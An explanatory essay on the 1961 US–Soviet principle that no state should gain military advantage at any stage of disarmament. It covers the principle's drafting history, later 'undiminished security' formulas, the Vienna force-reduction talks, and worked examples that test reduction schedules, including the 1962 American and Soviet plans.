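# The principle that no state gains military advantage at any stage of disarmament

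## What the 1961 principle says and how it was agreed

On 20 September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union sent the United Nations the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961), which set out eight principles for negotiating the abolition of national armed forces. Under paragraph 5, all measures should be "balanced so that at no stage of the implementation of the treaty" might "any State or group of States gain military advantage", with security "ensured equally for all". Anyone who drafts a schedule of reductions under this rule, the balance criterion, has to show that every stage meets it, and the wording gives less help with this than it appears to.

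Valerian Zorin and Adlai Stevenson, who represented the two countries at the UN, signed the covering letter. John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, had negotiated the text with Zorin, so it is also called the McCloy–Zorin Accords.

### What paragraph 5 requires

"Balanced" is a looser word than "equal". Two states can make balanced cuts without destroying the same number of weapons, as long as their cuts offset each other. The wording doesn't settle whether each measure has to balance on its own or whether an uneven cut in missiles can be offset by an uneven cut in tanks. The second reading is much easier to satisfy when the two sides have different weapons.

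The words "at no stage" are the hardest part of the principle to satisfy. The goal was general and complete disarmament, meaning the abolition of all national forces and weapons except those a state needs for internal order. Two states that have both reached that goal are roughly even, whatever they started with. Before then, however, one may have given up its missiles while the other still has its tanks, so a schedule that ends fairly can still include a year in which one side could win a war. Paragraph 5 rules out such a year even if no state intends to exploit it, because the test is what a state could gain.

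The phrase "group of States" extends the principle to alliances. By 1961 the United States led NATO and the Soviet Union led the Warsaw Pact. A disarmament schedule that kept the two countries even might still leave the alliances uneven once British and French forces, or American bases abroad, were counted.

The clause on equal security is the vaguest. Security depends on geography and allies as well as weapons, and nobody can count it the way they can count missiles. Read literally, the clause might justify unequal forces, because a state with long borders and hostile neighbours could argue that it needs more troops than an island state to be equally safe.

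### The other seven principles

Paragraphs 1 to 3 set out the goal that war should no longer be a way of settling disputes, and that each state should keep only the non-nuclear forces it needs to maintain order and protect its citizens, while supplying men for a UN peace force. States would give up everything else, including armies, bases, stocks of nuclear, chemical and bacteriological weapons, the means of delivering them, military training and military budgets. Paragraph 6 provides for strict inspection from beginning to end under a new International Disarmament Organization, with no veto over where its inspectors go. Paragraph 7 is about strengthening the UN's machinery for keeping the peace. Paragraph 8 commits negotiators to keep working towards the total programme while allowing early agreement on parts of it.

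Paragraph 4 matters most for the balance criterion because it requires disarmament to proceed in stages. A stage is a main phase of a disarmament programme, and a step is a shorter instalment within a stage. For example, the American plan of 1962, the *Outline of Basic Provisions of a Treaty on General and Complete Disarmament*, had three stages, with three years for each of the first two. Under paragraph 4, the parties carry out the stages in an agreed sequence, and every measure and stage has a time limit. They move to the next stage only after reviewing the last one and deciding that everyone has carried out its measures, that inspectors have verified this, and that any extra inspection arrangements for the next stage are ready.

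The stages provide the fixed points at which to check the balance. Without time limits, a state could stall at whatever point in the schedule favoured it. The drafters did not specify who decides when to move to the next stage, or what happens if one party refuses.

### The order of steps, 1946 to 1955

The two governments had been arguing since 1946 about which steps should come first. That year the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, named after its negotiator, Bernard Baruch. An international authority would first take control of atomic energy, and the Americans would then give up their bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Each order left one side exposed, because the American plan let the United States keep its monopoly while inspectors worked in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet plan disarmed the Americans before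 they had any assurance that nobody else was building a bomb. Fifteen years later, Stevenson still blamed the Soviet rejection for "tragic consequences", according to the record of the United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961).

For years afterwards the Soviet Union called for an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons, whatever happened to conventional forces. On 11 June 1954 Britain and France proposed a memorandum that linked nuclear and conventional reductions in phases. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, date the shift in Soviet policy to 30 September 1954, when Moscow said it was willing to negotiate on that basis.

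By the spring of 1955 both sides accepted two stages of conventional cuts but disagreed about when the nuclear ban should come. The Western powers wanted it at the end of the second stage, and the Soviet Union wanted it at the beginning. In April Britain and France proposed a point midway between the two, and on 10 May the Soviet Union adopted the Western timing outright.

The May proposal did not settle how to move from one stage to the next. The Western powers wanted each transition to depend on a report from the control organ, with only tentative deadlines. Soviet officials, as Clemens and Griffiths report, called this "residual elements of Baruch Plan". They wanted a fixed timetable of six to twelve months a stage, which Western officials derided as automatic. Paragraph 4 of the 1961 text combines time limits, which reflect the Soviet position, with the Western requirement for a decision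 before each new stage.

### "Military advantage" enters the text

The General Assembly endorsed the goal of general and complete disarmament in November 1959. Britain had outlined a three-stage plan to the Assembly on 17 September, but the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, overshadowed it the next day by proposing to complete disarmament in four years. A committee of ten countries, five from each bloc, met in Geneva in 1960 to work on the goal but made no progress.

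The language of paragraph 5 was already in use there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Disarmament Talks Break Down* (1960) quotes the Soviet plan of June 1960 from the *New York Times*. The plan promised that no state would "at any stage" obtain "military advantages over other states". Its first stage would have abolished all delivery vehicles (the missiles, aircraft and other carriers that bring a nuclear weapon to its target). Britain and the United States objected that this would remove the nuclear deterrent before anyone had reduced conventional forces, giving the Soviet Union an advantage. Zorin replied that if the West found the plan not balanced enough, the two sides could easily correct it. The Soviet bloc walked out on 27 June.

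A closer forerunner came from a third party in March 1961, when the Commonwealth Prime Ministers (1961) agreed that states should phase nuclear and conventional reductions so that no country or group of countries would at any stage obtain "a significant military advantage". Their governments forwarded this to the UN on 12 September, in the middle of the last round of American–Soviet talks, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 Sep 1961 from the Permanent Representatives* (1961). Paragraph 5 of the Agreed Principles lacks the word "significant", which makes its rule much stricter on paper, since a schedule that slightly favoured one side for a month would pass the Commonwealth test but fail this one.

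McCloy and Zorin held talks in Washington from 19 to 30 June 1961, in Moscow from 17 to 29 July, and in New York from 6 to 19 September. On the first afternoon, McCloy circulated an American draft. It required disarmament to proceed so that "at no time would its progress adversely affect the security of any State", but did not mention military advantage. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19* reproduces the text.

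The June test compares a state with its own earlier position, whereas the final one compares it with its rivals, so the two can give different results. If both sides scrapped the radars that warn them of an attack, neither would gain an advantage, but both might well be less safe. A state might also fall behind a rival and still have ample means to deter it. The final paragraph's clause about security keeps part of the June idea, although "equally" again makes it a comparison between states.

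The first round did not reach such questions. Zorin wanted a single treaty covering all of disarmament. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*, he asked why the Americans would accept time limits for individual measures but would not add them up. McCloy was willing to work on one treaty but would not give up the option of putting early measures into effect before the rest was ready.

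A Soviet draft appeared only at the end of the Moscow round. Khrushchev had just met McCloy and spent much of the meeting attacking Kennedy's speech on Berlin. According to the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he closed by saying that Zorin would hand over a statement of principles on the plane. The American embassy thought this a shrewd move that "substantially improves Sov position", and the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 305 from Moscow, July 28* lists the amendments the draft would need. Some are long, but the only one for paragraph 5 is to delete the words "general and complete".

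This is the best evidence of who introduced "military advantage". Five weeks later the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 428 to USUN, September 2* sent the delegation a revised American draft. Its paragraph 5 begins "All measures of disarmament should be balanced". The agreed version restores "general and complete", but the two otherwise match almost word for word, including the rule on military advantage. If the Soviet paragraph already contained that rule, it would read like the American draft after the embassy's deletion. This remains an inference, because the embassy did not copy the Soviet paragraph. Together with the Soviet plan of 1960, however, the draft makes a Soviet origin most likely, which would mean that the Americans replaced their own test with the Soviet one.

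### A signature with low expectations

The US government had little hope for the New York round. The Soviet Union had resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere on 1 September, and the confrontation over Berlin was at its height. In the State Department's September telegram, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the delegation that an agreement on principles in these conditions would confuse public opinion and "be a sham rather than reality". He wanted no unnecessary concessions.

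Zorin accepted almost all of the draft that McCloy's team tabled on 14 September. By the 18th, the Soviet side objected to only one sentence, in paragraph 6, on inspecting the forces a state retains after a cut. McCloy and his colleague Arthur Dean advised Kennedy to drop the sentence and sign, mostly for the sake of appearances. In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, they conceded that opponents or enthusiasts could present the statement of principles as "more meaningful than it actually is", but they thought a refusal would look worse, as though the United States were looking for a pretext. They also liked the prospect of breaking the Soviet "monopoly" on general and complete disarmament. They recommended telling the press that this was a limited step which removed an obstacle to negotiations. Rusk agreed by telephone the next day that he could live with the statement, noting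 that "it is not a disarmament agreement or plan."

In November 1961 Zorin asked the General Assembly to endorse the principles, and it did so unanimously on 20 December, in resolution 1722. The new Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament worked in the light of the principles and that resolution. It considered the rival American and Soviet plans in 1962, according to United Nations records.

### Why both governments could accept it

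As far as the telegrams show, the United States and the Soviet Union hardly discussed the rule about advantage, though their very different forces might have given them reason to dispute it. The Soviet Union was stronger in conventional arms, while the United States and Britain, as Clemens and Griffiths note, relied mainly on nuclear delivery vehicles and overseas bases for deterrence.

The United States and the Soviet Union probably both accepted the principle because each could read it as a ban on what it feared from the other. Zorin read it this way within two months of signing, in a speech to the United Nations committee on 15 November. The first stage of the new American programme included cuts in delivery vehicles but no measures on foreign bases. He maintained that the Soviet Union was ahead in delivery vehicles and had no foreign bases, so the programme would weaken its principal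 means of defence and leave American bases intact, contrary to the principle the United States had just accepted. The West had made a similar complaint about Zorin's own plan in June 1960, that it would remove the nuclear deterrent and leave the Soviet army in place.

Both complaints have some merit, and the eight paragraphs do not settle either one. McCloy and Zorin did not say how to measure advantage, whether by counting weapons, estimating their firepower or guessing who would win a war. They also did not say how large a gap would count. Italy's delegate, Gaetano Martino, had warned about this kind of drafting a year earlier. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1119th Meeting* (1960), he said the ten-nation talks had stalled because the two sides could not agree on what the Assembly's 1959 resolution meant, and that new directives open to varying interpretations would only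 bring another deadlock.

The 1961 principles do not assign anyone to judge whether a disarmament measure gives one side a military advantage. Under paragraph 6, the International Disarmament Organization checks that states keep their obligations. The review in paragraph 4 establishes whether the parties have carried out and verified the previous stage's measures. A schedule could pass both checks and still give one side an advantage. Each government therefore had to judge the balance for itself before it signed anything.

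## Deciding what counts as a military advantage

McCloy and Zorin did not define "military advantage", so anyone who drafts a reduction schedule has to choose a definition first. The choice matters a lot, because a schedule can pass under one reasonable definition and fail badly under another. At least four definitions fit the wording of paragraph 5:

- Ratio test: in each category of weapon, the ratio between the two sides' forces stays the same.
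- Gap test: the numerical gap between the two sides does not widen in any category.
- War-outcome test: neither side's chance of winning a war, or of deterring one, changes.
- Own-security test: no side is less secure than it was before, whatever happens to the other.

The ratio and gap tests appeal to negotiators because they require only a count of weapons, but they can easily give different results. Suppose one side has 1,000 missiles and the other has 500, and each destroys 400. The gap is still 500, but the ratio has risen from 2:1 to 6:1. A government with 100 missiles facing 600 would say the other side had gained an advantage, so the gap test is a poor guide when the cuts are deep.

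The war-outcome test comes closest to what governments worry about, but applying it requires a theory of how a war would go, and rivals rarely share one. McCloy's draft of June 1961 uses the own-security test. The two tests give different results when a state loses an ability that it needs only for attack. For example, if an army scraps the portable bridges it would use to cross rivers into enemy territory, its chance of winning a war of conquest falls, so the measure fails the war-outcome test. But its own country is no easier to invade, so the measure passes the own-security test.

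### Testing three schedules on Side A and Side B

Suppose one state, Side A, has 1,000 missiles and 50 army divisions, and another, Side B, has 500 missiles and 100 divisions. (A division has roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers.) Each side leads 2 to 1 in one category. A is a crude stand-in for the United States in 1961, and B for the Soviet Union.

The table shows what each side would keep under three schedules. An across-the-board cut reduces every category by the same percentage on both sides. An equal ceiling sets the same maximum for both, so the side with more gives up more.

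| Schedule | Side A keeps | Side B keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reduction | 1,000 missiles, 50 divisions | 500 missiles, 100 divisions |
| Abolish all missiles | 0 missiles, 50 divisions | 0 missiles, 100 divisions |
| Across-the-board cut of 30 percent | 700 missiles, 35 divisions | 350 missiles, 70 divisions |
| Equal ceilings | 350 missiles, 35 divisions | 350 missiles, 35 divisions |

Under the equal ceilings, A loses 65 percent of its missiles and 30 percent of its divisions. For B, the percentages are reversed.

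All three schedules pass the gap test, so the test is not much use for choosing between them. The missile gap shrinks from 500 to either 350 or zero, and the gap in divisions either stays at 50 or shrinks.

Only the across-the-board cut clearly passes the ratio test. Equal ceilings replace both 2 to 1 leads with parity. Abolishing all missiles does not change the ratio of divisions, but it leaves no missile ratio to compare, though one could argue that the ratio held until the last missiles were eliminated. The ratio test is therefore awkward to apply to general and complete disarmament, which ends near zero in every major category.

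Abolishing the missiles is also the easiest case to judge under the war-outcome and own-security tests. The schedule fails both because B ends up with twice as many divisions as A, and A has nothing to offset them. Britain and the United States objected to the Soviet plan of June 1960 on essentially these grounds.

Judging the other two schedules requires some assumptions. Suppose that each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile on the ground, and that a side needs at least 100 surviving missiles to deter a surprise attack. At the start, A can aim two missiles at each of B's 500. On average, a quarter of B's missiles, or 125, would survive, so B can deter an attack.

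After the 30 percent cut, A can still aim two missiles at each of B's, and a quarter of B's missiles would still survive. But a quarter of B's remaining 350 is only about 88, too few to deter A. The across-the-board cut therefore fails both the war-outcome test and the own-security test, even though the ratio of missiles is unchanged.

This result depends on the invented threshold. If B needed only 80 surviving missiles, it would still have enough, and if both sides had started with ten times as many missiles, the cut would hardly matter. In general, deterrence requires some absolute number of surviving weapons, so a proportional cut that is harmless to large arsenals can be dangerous to small ones.

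Armies have a similar problem. If A has 50 divisions to defend a 700-kilometre frontier, each covers 14 kilometres. After a cut to 35 divisions, each has to cover 20. B's army has shrunk in proportion, but B can choose where to concentrate an attack, while A has to watch the whole frontier.

Equal ceilings protect B's missiles better. A now has only one missile for each of B's 350, so 175 of B's would survive an attack, more than at the start. If B attacked, 175 of A's missiles would survive, down from 750 but still above the threshold. A also no longer faces an army twice the size of its own. On these assumptions, both sides pass the own-security test, though A might still object if it had promised to protect allies with its extra missiles.

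The same schedule probably fails the war-outcome test. B might well have won a land war at the start, but afterwards it would have no better than even odds. A surprise attack by A could destroy only half of B's missiles, down from three quarters. Perhaps the two changes cancel out, but A and B would need to agree on a model of the whole war to show it.

| Test | Abolish all missiles | 30 percent cut | Equal ceilings |
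| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio | Unclear | Pass | Fail |
| Gap | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| War outcome | Fail | Fail | Fail, unless the changes cancel out |
| Own security | Fail | Fail | Pass |

None of the three schedules passes every test. The table also covers only the end of each schedule, whereas paragraph 5 applies throughout. If A cut its missiles to 350 before B disbanded any divisions, A would temporarily be behind in both categories.

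### From "advantage" to "undiminished security"

Later negotiators mostly stopped talking about advantage. In the 1970s the prevailing phrase became "undiminished security", meaning that no party should be less secure during or after reductions.

The principle of undiminished security was in use by June 1973, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact were preparing for talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in Central Europe. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 24 June President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a communiqué that based the talks on "the principle of the undiminished security of any of the parties". Four days later the communiqué from the preparatory meeting in Vienna applied the same principle to the scope and timing of any reductions.

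This appears to be the own-security test, since it involves no comparison with a rival. It is also easier to agree to, because two governments that disagree about who is ahead can still both promise not to make anyone less safe.

Each side decides for itself what its security requires. NATO's members settled their own interpretation on 16 October, two weeks before the opening of the talks, which the West called mutual and balanced force reductions (MBFR). In NATO's then-secret *Alliance Approach to Negotiations on MBFR* (1973), undiminished security meant "the maintenance, and if possible, the enhancement" of the alliance's military position. The allies wanted to minimise the loss of their own combat capability and secure the largest possible reduction in the Warsaw Pact's.

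An alliance that improves its position at its rival's expense has gained a military advantage in the 1961 sense, so the two formulas differ more than they appear to. In NATO's defence, this was a negotiating brief, and most governments enter talks hoping to come out stronger. The Warsaw Pact's own instructions were probably not much more generous. The allies also believed they were starting from behind, and if they were right, some enhancement would only have helped them catch up.

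In 1978 the UN General Assembly held a special session on disarmament. Under paragraph 29 of its *Final Document of the Tenth Special Session of the General Assembly*, no state or group of states may "obtain advantages over others at any stage" of disarmament. The next sentence sets the objective for each stage as "undiminished security at the lowest possible level of armaments and military forces".

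The 1978 version drops the word "military" before "advantages". Read literally, the rule is therefore broader, because a state might object to a measure that gave a rival an economic or political benefit. There is no sign in the paragraph that the drafters intended this, but a government looking for a reason to refuse a measure could use the wording.

The two halves can also conflict. In the example, equal ceilings leave both sides secure enough, yet B could complain that A gained an advantage by catching up on land. The UN General Assembly was more specific about Europe, where it wanted "approximate equality and parity" and undiminished security for all states, including those outside the alliances. For nuclear weapons, it asked negotiators to consider the relative size and quality of existing arsenals, which could support either proportional cuts or larger cuts by the state with the largest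 arsenal.

By 1989 the principle was being stated without the word "advantage". On 10 January that year the 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed a mandate for new talks on conventional forces, which the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe attached to the concluding document of its Vienna meeting (CSCE, 1989). The mandate listed "the elimination of disparities prejudicial to stability and security" among its objectives and allowed equal ceilings as one method. The process was to move step by step so that each participant's security was "not affected adversely at any stage".

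That last clause closely matches wording McCloy had proposed in June 1961 and dropped by September. The negotiators had returned to the own-security test after 28 years, this time with an explicit instruction to remove imbalances. They gave priority to removing the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action. A state that loses such a capability is worse off under the war-outcome test, so that test would have ruled out the main purpose of the talks.

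The phrase "undiminished security" is still used in nuclear diplomacy. At the 2010 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers committed to disarming in a way that promotes undiminished and increased security. Adding "increased" sets a higher standard, since a schedule that left everyone exactly as safe as before would no longer be enough.

The later texts also differ over whose security counts. Paragraph 5 covers states and groups of states, while the 1989 mandate protects "each participant". A schedule can keep two alliances level and still leave one member worse off. In Vienna in the 1970s, the West proposed a single ceiling for each alliance. The East wanted limits on each country, because under a shared ceiling the West German army could grow as other NATO armies shrank.

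### Whether to preserve an existing lead or remove it

These formulas don't specify how to treat a lead that one side already has, so its treatment depends largely on which test the drafter chooses. The ratio test requires keeping every lead in proportion, while the own-security test allows the drafter to remove a lead as long as no state ends up less safe.

The Vienna talks are the clearest example of the dispute, which extended even to their name. The Soviet Union objected that the word "balanced" presupposed larger cuts by the Warsaw Pact, and the official title left it out, as the New Zealand newspaper the Press reported in *M.F.R. talks begin* (1973). Twelve years earlier, the Soviet Union had signed a statement that all disarmament measures "should be balanced".

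NATO wanted a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops on each side. The East proposed that both sides reduce their forces by the same percentage, about 17 percent over three years. Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, gives the Western estimates of November 1973, which were 925,000 ground troops for the Warsaw Pact and 777,000 for NATO. With these figures the two proposals work out as follows:

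| Proposal | Warsaw Pact keeps | NATO keeps | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reduction | 925,000 | 777,000 | 148,000 |
| 17 percent cut | about 768,000 | about 645,000 | about 123,000 |
| Common ceiling | 700,000 | 700,000 | none |

The ceiling would have cost the Warsaw Pact 24 percent of its troops and NATO 10 percent. The principle of equality was neutral, but NATO chose the number. It had decided to cut its ground forces by at most 10 percent, and it set the ceiling at roughly what that would leave.

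NATO also used percentages when they suited it. For the first phase of reductions, which covered only American and Soviet troops, it proposed that each country withdraw 15 percent, or about 68,000 Soviet and 29,000 American soldiers.

According to Brady, Eastern negotiators maintained that the two sides were already at parity, and that the demand for larger Eastern cuts was therefore a thinly disguised attempt to gain an advantage. If they were right about parity, they were right about the demand too, because larger Eastern cuts would have put NATO ahead.

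The two sides disagreed about both the facts and the principle. The East gave way on the principle in June 1978, when it accepted a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops on condition that the West accept Eastern figures for the Warsaw Pact's forces. The East had counted 805,000 ground troops at the start of 1976, and the Western estimate was more than 150,000 higher. To reach the ceiling, the East would have had to withdraw 105,000 troops by its own count and over 255,000 by the Western one. The agreed ceiling was of little use without agreement on the starting number, and by 1981 there was still no treaty.

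The word "gain" in paragraph 5 provides a reasonable argument for preserving existing leads, since a state that keeps its lead gains nothing, while a rival that catches up does. Leads may also offset one another. State A may have built its missiles because State B had so many divisions, and removing only one of these leads would upset any balance between them.

The second point is serious because governments seldom negotiate about everything at once. The 1989 mandate covered land-based conventional forces and excluded nuclear weapons and navies. If A and B negotiated on the same basis and set an equal ceiling of 35 divisions, B would lose 65 of its 100 divisions and A would keep all 1,000 missiles. The cut would eliminate a disparity on land and leave A ahead overall.

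However, the final goal of the 1961 principles rules out permanent leads. If both states end up with only police and internal security forces, whichever is ahead must lose its lead at some point, and the promise of security "ensured equally for all" is hard to reconcile with permanent inferiority. An existing lead may also be what makes war likely. NATO took that view of the Warsaw Pact's forces in Central Europe, and the 1989 mandate incorporated the general idea.

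Preserving leads also rewards a state for building up before the talks. If B raised 50 divisions as negotiations were getting under way, it would have 150. A 30 percent cut would then leave it with 105, more than the 100 it had before the buildup. Negotiators can reduce this problem by counting from an earlier date, but then they have to agree on the date and on how many divisions B had at the time.

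Both sides in the Cold War also argued that equal numbers would not make them equal in practice. NATO pointed out that Soviet troops withdrawn from East Germany could return overland from the western Soviet Union, while American troops would have to cross an ocean.

Soviet negotiators called their own version of the argument "equality and equal security", and the two countries put that formula into the preamble of SALT II, their 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviets argued that they faced British, French and Chinese nuclear weapons as well as American ones, so having the same number as the United States would leave them less secure. If A had 350 missiles and an ally with 150, B could use this argument to claim 500. "Equality" would support a ceiling of 350 for both and "equal security" an extra 150 for B, and the formula doesn't include a rule for which comes first.

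The political scientist Hans Morgenthau doubted that rivals could settle such questions by argument. In his 1948 textbook *Politics Among Nations*, he argued that states compete in arms because they compete for power, so they can agree on a ratio of arms only after settling the political conflict behind it. The Vienna record fits this view fairly well. The East conceded the principle of equality in 1978, but no agreement on numbers followed, and both alliances accepted the removal of disparities only in 1989, when the Cold War was winding down.

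On balance, the case for removing leads is stronger, at least for a programme meant to end in complete disarmament, but only if the schedule covers the categories in which each side is ahead. Equal ceilings on both missiles and divisions require comparable sacrifices from A and B. With a ceiling on divisions alone, B would make A more secure and get nothing in return.

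## Deciding which weapons to cut first: the American and Soviet plans of 1962

A schedule can cover every category in which either side leads and still fail the balance criterion if it starts with the wrong category. In the spring of 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a complete programme to the eighteen-nation committee in Geneva. Both programmes ended in general and complete disarmament and repeated the rule in paragraph 5 almost word for word, but they differed in what was to be destroyed first.

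### The forces on each side

The figures below are rounded, and most of the Soviet ones are later estimates.

| Late 1962 | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intercontinental missiles | 200 | 40 |
| Bombers able to reach the other country | 1,500 | 150 |
| Missiles on submarines | 140 | 100, all short-range |
| Medium-range missiles on land | 100, in Britain, Italy and Turkey | 500 or more |
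| Nuclear warheads | 25,000 | 3,000 |
| Men under arms | 2.8 million | 3 to 3.6 million |

The United States had about nine times as many intercontinental missiles and long-range bombers as the Soviet Union. CIA analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had temporarily deceived the world about their strategic power, and that their real capabilities fell short of both their political ambitions and the American challenge.

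The Soviet Union was in a much stronger position in Europe. Its medium-range missiles could not reach the United States but could destroy most West European cities. American intelligence estimated that it had about 150 divisions, many of them understrength, while the US Army had 16. The United States also depended on its allies' territory, with hundreds of bases and installations abroad and about 400,000 troops in Europe. The Soviet Union had large forces in East Germany, Poland and Hungary, but it could withdraw them by rail.

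### The two plans

Potyarkin and Kortunov (1986), in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament*, reprint the Soviet draft treaty of 15 March 1962 with its later amendments. The draft allowed four years for the whole programme. In the 15-month first stage, the parties would destroy all their delivery vehicles, close all foreign bases and bring home all troops stationed abroad.

The draft's broad definition of delivery vehicles covered missiles, bombers, all submarines, and any warship, military aircraft or artillery piece that could deliver a nuclear weapon. It would therefore have eliminated aircraft carriers and many fighter-bombers, although they also had conventional uses. The parties would have destroyed the nuclear weapons in the second stage.

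The American outline of 18 April proposed across-the-board cuts. According to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962), the parties would destroy 30 percent of their major armaments in a three-year first stage, half of the remainder in a three-year second stage, and the rest in a third stage of unspecified length. A party with 100 tanks would have 70 after the first stage and 35 after the second. The percentages applied to each type of weapon, such as the B-52 bomber or the Atlas missile, so no party could meet its quota by scrapping only obsolete models.

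President Kennedy had settled the main points on 9 March. Foster (1962), in *Memorandum for the File, March 9*, records that Kennedy decided not to single out strategic delivery vehicles for early reduction, though he was willing to hear the case again. William Foster directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the US agency responsible for these negotiations. The 30 percent cut excluded warheads because the Americans thought warhead stockpiles were too hard to inspect.

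| | Soviet draft, March 1962 | American outline, April 1962 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery vehicles left after stage 1 | None | 70 percent |
| Delivery vehicles left after stage 2 | None | 35 percent |
| Nuclear warheads, stage 1 | No cut | No cut, but production of bomb material ends and some existing uranium goes to peaceful uses |
| Nuclear warheads, stage 2 | All destroyed | Cut by percentages still to be agreed |
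| Bases | All foreign bases close in stage 1 | Agreed bases at home and abroad close from stage 2 |
| Force level after stage 1 | 1.7 million each | 2.1 million each |
| Force level after stage 2 | 1 million each | 1.05 million each |

The gap between the two force levels was wider than it looks, because the Soviet figures included civilian employees while the American ones covered only full-time uniformed personnel. The US armed forces employed about a million civilians at the time. The United States would have had to cut a quarter of its force to reach 2.1 million under its own definition, and more than half to reach 1.7 million under the Soviet one.

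Both governments proposed an equal ceiling on manpower, but the American outline kept every existing ratio between the two sides' weapons. If the figures in the first table are right, the outline's first stage would have left the United States with about 1,190 intercontinental missiles and bombers and the Soviet Union with about 130.

In the example of Side A and Side B, the Soviet first stage corresponds roughly to abolishing all missiles and the American one to the 30 percent cut. Both schedules failed the own-security test, so it was reasonable for each government to worry about the other's plan.

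### How each side used paragraph 5

Western governments objected to the Soviet draft for the same reason as in 1960. After 15 months the United States would have no missiles, bombers, carriers or submarines, and its troops would be across the Atlantic from Europe. The Soviet army would be smaller but still within a few days' drive of West Germany. From the first day, another article would bar nuclear-capable ships and aircraft from leaving home territory, so the United States would find it very hard to send help.

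Western delegations concluded that the Soviet plan would upset the military balance and so breach the Agreed Principles, according to a summary of their case by Czechoslovakia's delegate, Klusák, in September 1964 (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting*, 1964). Klusák called it "utterly groundless" to read any paragraph of the principles as requiring the existing balance to continue. He thought the balance itself was the danger, and that the sooner the parties changed it radically, the better.

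Klusák was right that the wording of paragraph 5 forbids a state to gain an advantage but does not require the present distribution of forces to last. However, a plan that does not use the existing balance as its standard needs another standard, and Klusák did not explain how the Soviet plan would protect Western Europe in the second year.

The Soviet government had already warned in its declaration of September 1959, also in the collection by Potyarkin and Kortunov, that every state tries to interpret the balance of armaments to its own advantage. Yet the same declaration required each state to keep the existing ratio among the branches of its armed forces until it finally disbanded them. The 1962 draft instead called for destroying the missiles, the bombers and much of the navy while most of the army remained.

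The Soviet bloc also argued that paragraph 5 supported its position. In June 1964 Bulgaria's delegate, Lukanov, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that starting with delivery vehicles accorded with the paragraph because it removed the nuclear danger with due regard for every country's security. He added that a NATO member, probably meaning France, had suggested the idea first. The committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Second Meeting* (1964) contains the speech.

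Another Bulgarian, Christov, had made a more pointed attack a year earlier by holding the Americans to their own rule. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1963), he noted that the United States wanted to cut everything except nuclear weapons by the same percentage. Each side would keep 90 percent of its delivery vehicles after the first year, 80 percent after the second and 70 percent after the third. He thought the remaining vehicles would "amply suffice" to deliver every existing warhead.

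Taken literally, that was probably an exaggeration, because many of the 25,000 American warheads were for short-range weapons that needed their own carriers. But a war fought with 70 percent of the delivery vehicles would have been almost as destructive. Christov cited an estimate by the American chemist Linus Pauling that the world's stockpiles had an explosive power of 320,000 megatons, and he put all the explosives of the Second World War at about 10 megatons.

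This shows that the first American stage would have done little to make nuclear war less terrible. It doesn't show that either side would have gained an advantage, since both would have kept their warheads. Christov argued that there would still be an advantage, because cutting tanks and aircraft by 30 percent and warheads not at all would make nuclear weapons a larger part of each side's strength. He did not say who would benefit, but it would presumably have been the United States, which had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

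The West replied that nobody could verify a cut in warheads. The British delegate, Joseph Godber, told the committee in May 1963 that complete control over past production of bomb material was impossible. A week after Christov's speech, Czechoslovakia's delegate, Simovic, used this admission against the West. He argued that if a state could hide up to 20 percent of its material, the safe course was to destroy the means of delivery, because hidden warheads would then be useless (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Forty-Third Meeting*, 1963).

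Simovic makes the best argument for the Soviet order of steps, which is that a missile with its launch pad is much easier to find than a few kilograms of plutonium. But a state with hidden bombs could still drop them from a civil airliner, which matters more once the other side has no air force. The argument also concerns only the nuclear danger and does not address ground forces.

### The nuclear umbrella

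The Soviet Union amended its draft several times in 1962. In July it raised the first-stage force level to 1.9 million and adopted the American percentage for conventional arms, with a cut of 30 percent in the first stage and a further 35 percent of the original level in the second.

The most important change came on 21 September, when the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the General Assembly that the two powers could each keep a limited number of intercontinental, anti-missile and anti-aircraft missiles, only on their own territory, until the end of the second stage. All other delivery vehicles on the list would still be eliminated in the first stage. Delegates called the retained missiles a "nuclear umbrella", since they would protect both countries while the rest of disarmament went ahead.

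This met part of the Western objection. Two states with small missile forces can still deter each other, so neither would have to disarm for years protected only by the other's good behaviour. But Gromyko did not say how many missiles each side would keep, and whether the umbrella would work depends on that number.

In the example, each side needs 100 missiles left after an attack that could destroy half its force. The smallest equal umbrella that meets this need is 200 missiles each, so Side A gives up 800 missiles and Side B gives up 300. If both also cut their divisions by 30 percent, as the amended Soviet draft proposed for conventional arms, A has 35 divisions left and B has 70.

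| | Side A before | Side A after | Side B before | Side B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Divisions | 50 | 35 | 100 | 70 |

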